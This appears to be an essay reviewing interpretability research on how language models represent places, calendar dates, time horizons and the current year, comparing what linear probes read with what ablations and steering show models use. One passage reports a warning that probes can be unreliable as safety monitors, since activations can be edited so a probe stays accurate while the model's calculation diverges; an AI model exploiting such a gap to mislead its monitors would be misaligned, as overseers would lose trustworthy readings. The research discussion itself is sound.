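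The proofs cover only word-embedding algorithms. For language models, the evidence is that the shapes match, but the models also do things the theory leaves out. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb, which distorts its static vector, but given a suitable prompt, Gemma moves it to its place on the circle over successive layers. The theory also doesn't show that a model uses the circle. Showing that requires experiments such as ablating calendar directions.

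### Whether a map made of word statistics is still a map

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "superficial statistics" or "grounded representations that reflect the real world". The work on word vectors suggests that these aren't mutually exclusive, because word statistics can reflect the real world. In Karkada and colleagues' model of the seasons, words occur together as they do because they share a hidden cause, the time of year, and the embedding recovers that cause. The same could hold for places. A map that someone reconstructs from train timetables is still a map. Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy and success on held-out names can't establish that language models have models of the world, but doesn't claim that they lack them.

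That narrower claim seems right. If an R² of 0.79 were enough for a world model, a table of static vectors would have one, and hardly anyone would say that the table believes Lisbon is west of Warsaw. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) still take the stronger reading in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They built a time axis by subtracting the vectors of early texts from those of late ones, ranked US presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 along it, and presented the recovered order as another sign of grounded representations. But presidents talk about different things in different decades, so we would expect word association to produce an order too.

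Tests could separate the two readings by setting a fact against its usual associations. Barenholtz proposes items whose described location or date differs from what their names suggest. Paris, Texas would be a simple case. If the context makes clear which Paris is meant, a model with a usable map should place it among Texan towns and give sensible answers about its distance from Dallas.

The other method is to intervene on the model, and recent work separates this from decoding. *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) studied a transformer trained on walks through Manhattan. A linear readout recovered the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 and 0.474 for the same architecture with random weights. The paper doesn't infer from this that the model uses the coordinates. Its evidence for use comes from a separate experiment on what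 it calls a goal compass.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (March 2026) studied spatial reasoning in language models. Linear probes read the relevant variables with an R² of at most 0.40, well below the scores for real-world places, but swapping mid-layer activations reliably shifted the models' answers in the predicted direction. The features were short-lived and differed between tasks, with little evidence of a single map shared across them. So a variable that probes read poorly can still affect a model's answers, and a model can use spatial information without using anything like the world map that probes recover from Llama-2.

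## Calendar dates that a probe can read and the model may not use

Conversely, a probe may read a variable almost perfectly along directions that the model's answers don't depend on. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss report such a case for calendar dates in *When and How Long?* (2026). They asked language models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). Then they compared the directions from which a probe reads the date with directions whose removal ruins the answer. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, got 42% of the questions right.

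### The day of the year as a point on a circle

A probe that predicts the day of the year as a number from 1 to 365 treats 31 December and 1 January as far apart, although they are neighbours. Fadnavis and colleagues put the days on a circle instead and gave the probe two targets for each day $d$:

$$\sin\frac{2\pi d}{365}, \qquad \cos\frac{2\pi d}{365}$$

15 March is day 74 of the year, which is 73 degrees round the circle, at (0.96, 0.29). 22 June is day 173, at 171 degrees and (0.16, −0.99). The two dates are 99 days apart, or 98 degrees. A circle is also a sensible guess about how the model represents dates, since word statistics alone arrange the months in a circle.

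A ridge regression probe was fitted to Gemma's activations for 3,650 prompts, ten for each day of the year. In layer 1, near the start of the model, it reached an R² of 0.981 on held-out prompts.

That is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a probe responded only to the name of the month and always predicted the middle of that month. The days of a month cover an arc of about 30 degrees, so such a probe would score

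$$R^2 = \left(\frac{\sin 15^\circ}{\pi/12}\right)^2 \approx 0.977$$

Nearly the whole score could therefore come from telling twelve words apart.

This helps to explain the result of a control in which Fadnavis and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Pythia 1.4B before training, when its weights were still random. The probe scored 0.956, compared with 0.998 after 143,000 training steps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the calendar, but it still turns "March" and "June" into different lists of numbers, and its layers preserve enough of the difference for a probe to detect. The probe learns the order of the months from the researchers' labels. In the study of walks through Manhattan, random weights gave only about half the trained model's score, but that probe had to place intersections that weren't in its training data, whereas this one was trained on days from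 every month.

So an R² close to 1 may mean only that the input has reached a layer in a form that a linear probe can sort. Training made Pythia's representation of dates more like a circle but barely changed the probe's score. Fadnavis and colleagues measured how much of the pattern of similarity between days follows a single yearly wave. This share grew from 0.002 to 0.063 during training, compared with 0.012 for a shuffled baseline.

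### Removing the probe's directions and removing four others

Next they deleted the probe's directions from Gemma's layer 1 while the model answered duration questions. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Deleting random directions instead lowered it by 0.04 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.94 over 25 draws, so the drop from deleting the probe's directions was within the variation among random deletions. INLP and LEACE, two methods that erase linearly readable information more thoroughly, didn't lower accuracy.

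They also used a version of distributed alignment search to find the four directions in the same layer that matter most to the answer. Deleting those directions lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. Deleting the directions that the same search found in other models lowered accuracy from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B.

A probe can miss what a model uses. For example, an activation might contain two numbers that both encode the date, the first exactly and the second with some noise. A probe will put all its weight on the first. If the later layers use the second instead, deleting the first number ruins the probe's predictions but does not change the model's answer.

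Fadnavis and colleagues state this in general terms. Let $x$ be the activation, $z$ the date and $f$ the model's output. The best direction for a probe and the most damaging direction to delete are, approximately,

$$u_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xz], \qquad u_{\text{used}} = \text{top eigenvector of } \mathbb{E}[\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top]$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The first depends only on how activations vary with the date, and the second on how strongly the later layers respond to a change. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that nothing in a deep network forces the two to coincide. That is true of networks in general, but training might still push later layers to read the cleanest copy of a variable, so how often the two differ is a matter for experiment.

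### The angle that chance predicts

The paper's main measurement is the readout-mediator angle, which is the angle between the probe's subspace and the one found by the search. Two subspaces with several dimensions have several angles between them. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. Fadnavis and colleagues averaged these angles and got 87.9 degrees for four-dimensional subspaces.

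That is almost a right angle, which suggests that the two subspaces have nothing to do with each other. But in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly everything is almost at right angles to everything else. Take a fixed direction and a random one of length 1. The squares of the random direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions averages $1/d$. The corresponding angle is 45 degrees in two dimensions, 55 in three and 88.8 in Gemma's 2,304. For two random subspaces of $k$ dimensions, the average squared cosine is $k/d$, which gives

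$$\theta_{\text{chance}} \approx \arccos\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} = \arccos\sqrt{\frac{4}{2304}} = \arccos\frac{1}{24} \approx 87.6^\circ$$

With two dimensions, the angle expected by chance is 88.3 degrees, and the measured angle was also 88.3. The probe is therefore as far from the damaging directions as a random direction would be. The angle was similar for probes from all 26 layers, and non-linear probes did no better.

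But the paper's own results show that a direction with an angle near chance isn't necessarily useless. The table lists four deletions from layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. In the third row, the deleted directions are those along which the activations vary most.

| Deleted directions | Angle to the subspace found by the search | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Four random ones | 87.6° (expected) | 0.04 |
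| The probe's | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| The four with the most variance | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| The four found by the search | 0° | 42 |

The high-variance directions are within a degree of the chance angle, yet the model loses nearly half its correct answers when they are deleted. Deleting the probe's directions does about as much damage as deleting random ones (last column), which counts against the probe. Fadnavis and colleagues summarise such comparisons as a damage ratio, the accuracy lost by deleting a chosen subspace divided by the average loss from deleting random subspaces of the same size. For the subspace found by the search, the ratio is 42/0.04, or 1,050. But the 0.04 is smaller than its own standard error of 0.19, so the true ratio has no meaningful upper limit. In the two larger models, the random deletions caused no loss of accuracy, so the ratio can't be calculated. The plain difference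 of 42 points is more reliable.

### Whether the four directions are the mechanism

Fadnavis and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search that, unlike the original, swaps nothing between inputs. They adjusted four directions over 400 steps so that deleting them would raise the model's error as much as possible. Deleting directions can ruin an answer even if the model doesn't use them to compute it. Because the search was designed to maximize error, a large increase is only weak evidence that the model computes its answer with these directions.

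Some of their results suggest that the deletion disrupts the model more broadly. Afterwards, none of Gemma's answers starts with a whole number. A model that had lost only the number of days should still give a number, and occasionally the right one. The error on the correct answer, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, also rises by about 69, which makes it far larger than the 12.5 that would result from guessing evenly among all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens.

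The random control is also weak, because it deletes much less of the activation. The four directions found by the search account for 19% of the activation's length, and four random ones for about 4%. A stricter control would delete other directions that also account for 19%.

Other checks show that the damage from deleting the four directions is fairly specific to the task and reproducible. The deletion left Gemma's accuracy at 100% on 80 addition prompts and 80 counting prompts, though accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about removing items from a set. Separate searches on two halves of the duration prompts found subspaces less than 15 degrees apart.

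It is also fairly specific to the prompt's wording. On prompts that called for an explicit comparison of dates, the same deletion only cut accuracy by about half, from 17.5% to 8.5%.

Fadnavis and colleagues also looked for the circuit that does the counting. They found attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose weights favour pairs of dates 30 or 61 days apart, the lengths of one and two months. They found no sign of a seven-day pattern. Deleting the ten strongest heads lowered the score by 17.2 points. The match with month lengths suggests that the heads are meaningful, but they came from a separate scan of the weights, so they support the four directions only indirectly. The scan also flagged more heads in the untrained Pythia model (133) than in the trained one (62). In Gemma, the scan's ranking of heads had almost no correlation (0.035)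 with a ranking based on a standard estimate of each head's effect on the answer.

The four directions probably contain something that Gemma needs to answer questions in this form, either the duration or a signal that a number of days should come next. The signal would fit the layer 1 finding, where the features closest to the four directions respond to forms of "to be", since these prompts end in "is". Moving the directions' content from the March question into another question could show which it is, because the answer should change to 99 if they hold the duration.

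The result about the probe doesn't depend on any of this, but it applies only to a deletion in layer 1, at the token before the answer, according to the paper's supplement. The model has barely begun to combine the two dates at that depth, and later layers can still read the dates from their own tokens.

A variable can also be spread so widely that no small deletion matters. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles, including Sudoku, by repeatedly refining an internal state. Probes read variables such as broken Sudoku rules with about 90% accuracy, but deleting the probes' directions had no more effect than deleting random ones. Deleting fifty features that another method ranked as important also did no more harm than deleting fifty random features. Blanking the entire main internal state at every step reduced accuracy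 on Sudoku cells by 19.3 points, so the network needs that state, but neither method found a small part of it that carries the solution.

### Fourier directions that change the answer

Probe directions sometimes matter. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not find the answer by moving six places round a circle, even though it represents months in a circle at the token that names the month.

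They showed this by taking the part of the layer 18 activation that holds the result for "six months after August" and putting it into an unrelated addition prompt. If Llama had computed the month directly, the addition prompt should have produced a month or the number 2. Instead it tended to produce 14, the sum of 8 (for August) and 6. Across all the month questions, Llama gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those where it added 100 and answered, for example, 114. Even when Llama had got the month wrong, the swap often produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

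They then fitted probes to the addition prompts alone. For a sum $n$ and a period $T$, each pair of probes predicts

$$\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \qquad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

The periods that worked best were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and have no special connection with twelve months or seven days. Period 2 separates odd sums from even ones, and period 10 gives the last digit. For "four months after March" the sum is 7, which lies at 180 degrees on the period-2 circle and 252 degrees on the period-10 circle. To change the sum to 6, the researchers moved the activation along the probes' directions to 0 and 216 degrees, and did the same for the other periods they used. The model should then answer June instead of July.

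This steering shifted Llama's answers towards the intended targets for months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes had not been trained on calendar questions. Random damage would not turn July into June, so these shifts are better evidence that the model uses the features than a fall in accuracy would be. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than in the unedited activations, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later layers.

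Both studies are evidence against the idea that a model answers calendar questions by moving around a calendar circle. At the last token, Llama combines the month with the number to be added, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25, after the sum had formed. A probe for the circle would have detected a real structure but missed the calculation. Probes for decimal sums found directions that affect the calculation.

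The two papers seem to disagree about addition. Fadnavis and colleagues also tested Gemma on sums of two single-digit numbers. Their probe scored an R² of 1.0, yet deleting its direction changed nothing, while deleting the four directions found by a new search reduced accuracy from 100% to 32%. But they had only 25 prompts, very few for a probe with 2,304 weights, and they intervened in layer 2. Llama doesn't form the sum until layer 18. If Gemma also adds late, a probe in layer 2 can calculate the sum from the two numbers, and there would be no reason to expect deleting its direction to affect Gemma's answers.

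They report a similar pattern for positions on a number line, where the model was right only 20% of the time. They had to drop a test on capital cities because Gemma got none of 50 right. That score is implausibly low for this model and suggests a fault in the prompts or the scoring.

### Time horizons and accuracy on date tasks

Other work on time does not test whether the model uses what a probe reads. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models represent a time horizon, meaning how far ahead a task looks. They trained probes to separate short horizons from long ones, then applied them to ten horizons from one day to 500 years. The readings rose roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, so going from one day to ten days changed them about as much as going from one year to ten years. The average R² for this logarithmic fit ranged from 0.905 to 0.954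 across models.

As controls, they used prompts that stated the horizon and prompts that only implied it, and compared the logarithmic curve with four alternatives. One of these used only the order of the levels, which matters because many curves will fit ten steadily rising averages well.

Their steering experiment had a different aim from Feucht and colleagues'. They moved activations from one horizon to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the ten levels, and measured how natural the resulting states were for the model. Nine of 14 comparisons showed no real difference. Moving in a straight line therefore seems as good as following the curve, but they didn't test whether it makes a model plan further ahead. They also report that the attention heads that represent the horizon most strongly are almost entirely different from the ones the model's behaviour depends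 on.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, in five languages. For each language, the researchers also measured how well a linear probe could read the year from a model's activations, scored by R². In languages with plenty of training text, such as English, R² was the strongest predictor of accuracy. In languages with little, such as Hausa, how badly the tokenizer broke up dates predicted accuracy better. One tokenizer splits the Hausa month "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba".

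This link could exist even if models ignored the directions that probes read. A better model may both arrange years more neatly and calculate better, without using that arrangement to calculate. The finding makes linear structure a good place to look for a mechanism, but only an intervention could show that the structure helps the model calculate.

Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the mismatch they found is probably "a general failure mode of probe-based interpretability", and they warn against relying on probes as safety monitors. They edited activations by hand so that, by their measure, the date calculation was off by 71 days while the probe was off by only 5.7. This shows that a probe can be far more accurate than the model's calculation, but the edit required full knowledge of both subspaces, so it doesn't show that a model would learn to separate them. Llama's Fourier directions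 are a counterexample to the general claim. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model uses or ignores the information a probe finds, and have to test this for each variable, task and place in the model where the probe reads. The same applies to simpler targets, such as the one-dimensional subspace for the year in the open model OLMo2.

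## What year a model takes it to be

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo2 family of language models along with the weights, so researchers can compare the year a model seems to assume with the years in its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and extends parts of it to other models. It finds that the year a model states when asked can differ from the year its grammar implies, and that changing one usually leaves the other unchanged.

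The researchers read both years from the model's outputs, not from a probe. Their evidence about the inside of the model comes from distributed alignment search and from knockouts, which set the output of part of the network to zero.

### A year from verb tense and a year from questions

The associative year comes from verb tense. The researchers give a model the words "In 1960 there" and look at the probabilities of the next word. "Was" puts 1960 in the past, and "will" puts it in the future. They repeat this for every year in a range and take the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past ones:

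$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was}) + p_y(\text{were}) < p_y(\text{is}) + p_y(\text{are}) + p_y(\text{will})\,\}$$

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| In 2022 there | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| In 2023 there | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
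| In 2024 there | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The past forms have more total probability than the present and future forms combined in 2022, and less in 2023, so the associative year is 2023. Present and future forms count together because a present form can introduce a future event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". A small shift in probability can change the associative year when the two totals are close. If 0.08 of the probability in the 2022 row moved from the past forms to the others, the associative year would be 2022.

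The declarative year is the rounded average of a model's answers to ten prompts for the current year. Base models get openings such as "Today, the year is", and instruction-tuned models get requests such as "As of today, what is the year?" The researchers use the most probable answer to each prompt. The average can be a year that the model never gave. For example, nine answers of 2100 and one of 2023 give a declarative year of 2092.

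In all 13 base models tested, the five verb forms received more than 90% of the next-word probability on average. Six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", produced a similar shift from past to present. Van Adrichem and colleagues also put the verb before the year, in pairs like "The party was fun in 2015" and "The party is fun in 2015". Both sentences became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff and much less probable after it. The researchers count this as support, but a model whose training text rarely mentioned later years would show the same drop.

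Two attempts to get a year from a model's factual knowledge failed. One used 29 events instead of dates, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. OLMo2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for future events. The other used prompts about the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the Winter Olympics. The base models gave an outdated answer to 81% of these prompts and the current one to 4%. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused to answer 54%. A model's use of tense can therefore be up to date while its factual answers are years out of date, perhaps because people keep writing about an Olympic host long after the Games.

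### Dating the training data

The associative year is a decent estimate of when a model's training text ends. Developers don't always publish that date, and asking the model is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates the cutoff by finding the date at which a model's answers about events get worse. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-4 was late 2024, which agrees with xAI's stated date of November 2024, but Grok-4's answer when asked was November 2023.

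In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used an earlier method based on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared this month with the associative year, and with a finer version that adds a month to the prompt, as in "In 2023 May there".

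| Base model | Training cutoff | Year from tense | Month from tense | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | Sep 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 | Mar 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Sep 2020 | 2019 | Jul 2020 | Mar 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Sep 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 | Mar 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | Sep 2020 | 2019 | Nov 2020 | Mar 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | 2022 | Jan 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 |
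| Falcon-RW 7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 | Jan 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | Jun 2023 | 2021 | Jan 2023 | Jun 2019 |
| OLMo2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2023 | Jan 2024 | Oct 2018 |
| OLMo2 7B | Dec 2023 | 2024 | Jan 2029 | Sep 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | Apr 2023 | Nov 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | Apr 2023 | May 2019 |

The average error is 0.85 years for the associative year, 0.75 for the version with months and 2.71 for perplexity. OLMo2 7B accounts for more than half of the total error in the version with months. Its associative year is one year late, but its estimate with months is five years late. The reason is unclear, but if its past and future totals stay close together for several years, adding a month to the prompt could move their crossing point a long way. Without this model, the average error for the version with months is about five months.

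Perplexity does well on the five models with 2020 cutoffs. All five trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the method finds exactly that date. Its six-month "error" on these models arises because Cheng and colleagues designed it to date a particular source within the training data, not the training data as a whole. On the eight newer models, its estimates are about four years early. Cheng and colleagues trace such failures to new web crawls, which contain many old pages, and to filters that miss near-copies. For example, RedPajama's training data includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but older versions from across the web outweigh it.

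Extra copies of old pages should harm the tense method less, because a page from 2019 contains few sentences about 2022, and those will mostly be in the future tense. This may be why eight of the 13 associative years are too early and only one is too late.

The 13 models in the comparison have only two cutoff years, 2020 and 2023. Guessing 2023 for every model would be wrong by 1.15 years on average, which is not much worse than the associative year and far better than perplexity. The associative year does separate the two groups of models, which no constant guess can do. But with only two cutoff years, the comparison provides less evidence than 13 models normally would that the error on a new model would be ten months.

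### When each year appears in training

OLMo2's pre-training has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected, higher-quality text. The associative year changed between them, from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. It then stayed about the same through all later training.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also applied the definition to the training text itself. They counted how often "In [year] there" preceded each verb form in samples from the two stages. The counts gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Counting years and verbs that appeared anywhere in the same sentence gave 2017 and 2023. So a table of word counts also has an associative year, just as word vectors contain much of the map read from Llama-2.

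The declarative year appears later. The table gives it for the 1B model, with its standard deviation over the ten prompts and the average probability the model assigned to its answers.

| Training so far | Declarative year | Standard deviation | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| Second stage | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| Released fine-tuned model | 2023 | 0.0 | 60.0% |
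| Researchers' fine-tuning, original data | 2023 | 0.0 | 47.5% |
| Researchers' fine-tuning, no years in the data | 2021 | 0.0 | 19.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the model has no stable answer. Some of the spread in its answers probably comes from the prompts, because base models had to continue texts such as "Write a story. Story: The year is", and a story can take place in any year. The instruction-tuned models got differently worded prompts, so the drop in spread doesn't come from training alone.

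The last two rows separate two effects of fine-tuning. For the final row, the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model still gave a single year, 2021. When they instead shifted all four-digit numbers in the data by a constant, such as 200, the stated year moved by about the same amount. They conclude that learning to follow instructions makes the model's answer consistent, and that the years in the fine-tuning data determine which year it gives.

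The 2021 result can't come from dates in the fine-tuning data, because there were none, and the most frequent year in the second stage of pre-training was 2010. The base model must already have contained some information about roughly when its text ended, which instruction training could bring out. The two years may therefore have more closely related origins than their later behaviour suggests.

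### Inside OLMo2

Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find out how OLMo2 7B gets from a year to a tense. They took pairs of prompts with different years between 1000 and 4000 and looked for a single direction that would change the verb's tense when swapped between the prompts. On the last token of the year, the swap worked from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction succeeded in 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where the tense should have stayed the same. They found no such direction in a network with random weights.

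Knockout experiments gave the same result. Each one zeroed the output of five neighbouring layers at a single token. Tense changed most when early layers were zeroed at the year or late layers at the end of the prompt. The second token of the year mattered more for future years. OLMo2's tokenizer splits 2002 into "200" and "2", so the first token of 1965, "196", is enough to settle the tense, but "202" isn't, because it can begin a past or a future year.

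This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but the direction holds something about the year in the prompt, not the current year. For example, if it contains the number 1960, and later weights produce "was" for anything below 2023 and "will" for anything above, then replacing 1960 with 2050 changes the verb even though 2023 is nowhere in the activation. The current year would then be a boundary built into the weights, and an auditor who fitted a probe at that token would read 1960.

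The direction might also hold only a past-or-future label, since the researchers scored only tense. A further test suggests it's closer to a number in the early layers. They moved the direction from sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" into the year prompts, and this worked in 88% to 100% of cases from layer 1 to layer 10. The success rate fell in later layers, to 35% at layer 22, so the direction seems to become more specific to dates. The swaps also don't locate the boundary precisely, because most years between 1000 and 4000 are centuries away from it.

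They studied the declarative year using only knockouts, on four kinds of prompt, such as "Current year:" and "What is the date today?" The tokens and layers that mattered differed across these kinds, and the first token was often the most important even when it had nothing to do with time. They conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism, and none shared with verb tense.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The tense prompts all had the same form, with the year in the same place, while the four kinds of question differed in wording and length, so two prompts could use the same stored year through different tokens. The researchers also measured only the probability of the first three digits, so they would have missed a knockout that changed 2023 to 2029. They have shown only that the stated year is harder to locate.

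Probes could in principle help here, but they need a label for the year the model takes as the present, and that label can be wrong. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. Larger models rated neighbouring years as more alike the further those years were from a reference year in the recent past or present. The estimated reference year was 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

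Li and colleagues thought other properties of the years had distorted these estimates, so they set the reference year to 2025 for every model. They then fitted linear probes to predict how far apart two years should seem from there:

$$d(i, j) = \big|\log|2025 - i| - \log|2025 - j|\big|$$

For two years on the same side of 2025, the formula gives a distance of 0.69 between 2005 and 2015, but only 0.05 between 1815 and 1825. The probes found this quantity in the later layers of larger models. But the researchers used 2025 to calculate the labels, so the results don't establish which year the model treats as the present. Testing that would require refitting the probes with other reference years, such as 2015 and 2020, and seeing which year fits best.

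### Attempts to change the year

Operators need models to work with today's date, so van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move both the stated year and the associative year of one small model, OLMo2 1B, to new targets. The simplest method was a system prompt, "The current year is [target year]". They tried every target from 1900 to 2250 on a version they had fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023". It stated the exact target year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched the target in only 1.7%. For a version fine-tuned without a system prompt, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

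The 1.7% success rate represents six of 351 targets. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match a target only if the target was in or near that range.

The second method was fine-tuning on data with shifted years. The third changed the weights directly with two editing tools. ROME, which inserts a single fact, targeted the stated year. MEMIT, which can make many changes at once, targeted tense, using sentences that begin like "In 2005 she" for most years between the old boundary and the new one. Each table cell gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

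| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of stated year | Edit of tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
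| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed only the year it targeted. Making both edits to one model might change both years, but if the model stored the current year in one place and used it everywhere, one edit should have changed both.

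Shifted fine-tuning seems to have worked better for 2029, 2041 and 2058, where the associative year moved most or all of the way. A second measure makes this doubtful. The associative cross-entropy averages, over all years from 1900 to 2250, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct tense, where the past is correct before the target year and the future from then on:

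$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \log p_y(\text{correct tense})$$

For the four years in the first table, after rescaling each row to add up to 1, the cross-entropy is 0.42 if the target is 2023 and 0.79 if it is 2025. Choosing the tense by coin toss gives 0.69. The three apparently successful shifts have cross-entropies of 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, all worse than the coin toss. At 1.52, the model typically gives the correct tense a probability of about 22%, so it must be using the wrong tense for many years far from the boundary, which the first crossing doesn't show.

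The shift to 2223 has the opposite problem. The crossing is at 2022, as if nothing had changed, but the cross-entropy is only 0.31. A model that preferred the present or future tense for every year from 2022 to 2222 would have scored at least 0.40, so this one must have preferred the past tense again for at least forty of those years. The associative year can therefore be a poor summary of how a model uses tense after fine-tuning. The edits of tense, however, produced a clean change from past to future, with a cross-entropy of 0.10 or less.

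Prompting needs no training, so the researchers could try it on larger models too. These are the shares of the 351 targets that each model matched exactly:

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
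| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The two years differ most clearly in Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, which stated every prompted year but changed their grammar for almost none. But Qwen3.5 27B changed its grammar for more than half of the targets, so "resists prompting" is too strong as a general description. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the associative year matched the target more often than the stated year did. Averaging ten answers may be part of the reason, because one story set in the wrong decade is enough to make the average miss the target. Size doesn't predict the results in any simple way, and the table doesn't show what much larger models do.

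Researchers could also change a model's activations while it runs. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) looks for activation directions that correspond to historical eras. It uses system prompts to confine a model to each era, gives it the same tasks every time, and averages the activations for each era. It then fits a continuous path through the averages, which lets researchers steer the model to dates in between. Because these directions come partly from role-play, they may represent an era's style more than an assumption about today's date. Measuring both years while steering the model would be an easy way to test this.

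### Two beliefs, a belief and a habit, or neither

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot whose system prompt gives the year as 2026. When asked the year, the chatbot answers 2026, but it continues "In 2025 there" with "will", as if 2025 were still in the future. The auditor could conclude that the chatbot has two beliefs about the year, one belief and one habit, or no single belief.

A model's choice of verb tense is arguably a habit rather than a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every state that represents something is a belief, because beliefs are judged by whether they are true. A model that continues "In 2025 there" is predicting a text that may have been written in 2023, so "will" can be a good prediction even if the model has correct information about today's date. Under a behavioural definition by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which *Evaluating Language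 Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts in similar form, a model believes an answer if it consistently gives that answer when asked directly. This also supports treating the year the model states as its belief.

But the stated year could also be a habit. OLMo2 1B reliably stated the prompted year only after fine-tuning with a year in its system prompt, and it may have learned to copy a number from the prompt into answers about the date. A definition based on direct questions can't distinguish such copying from belief.

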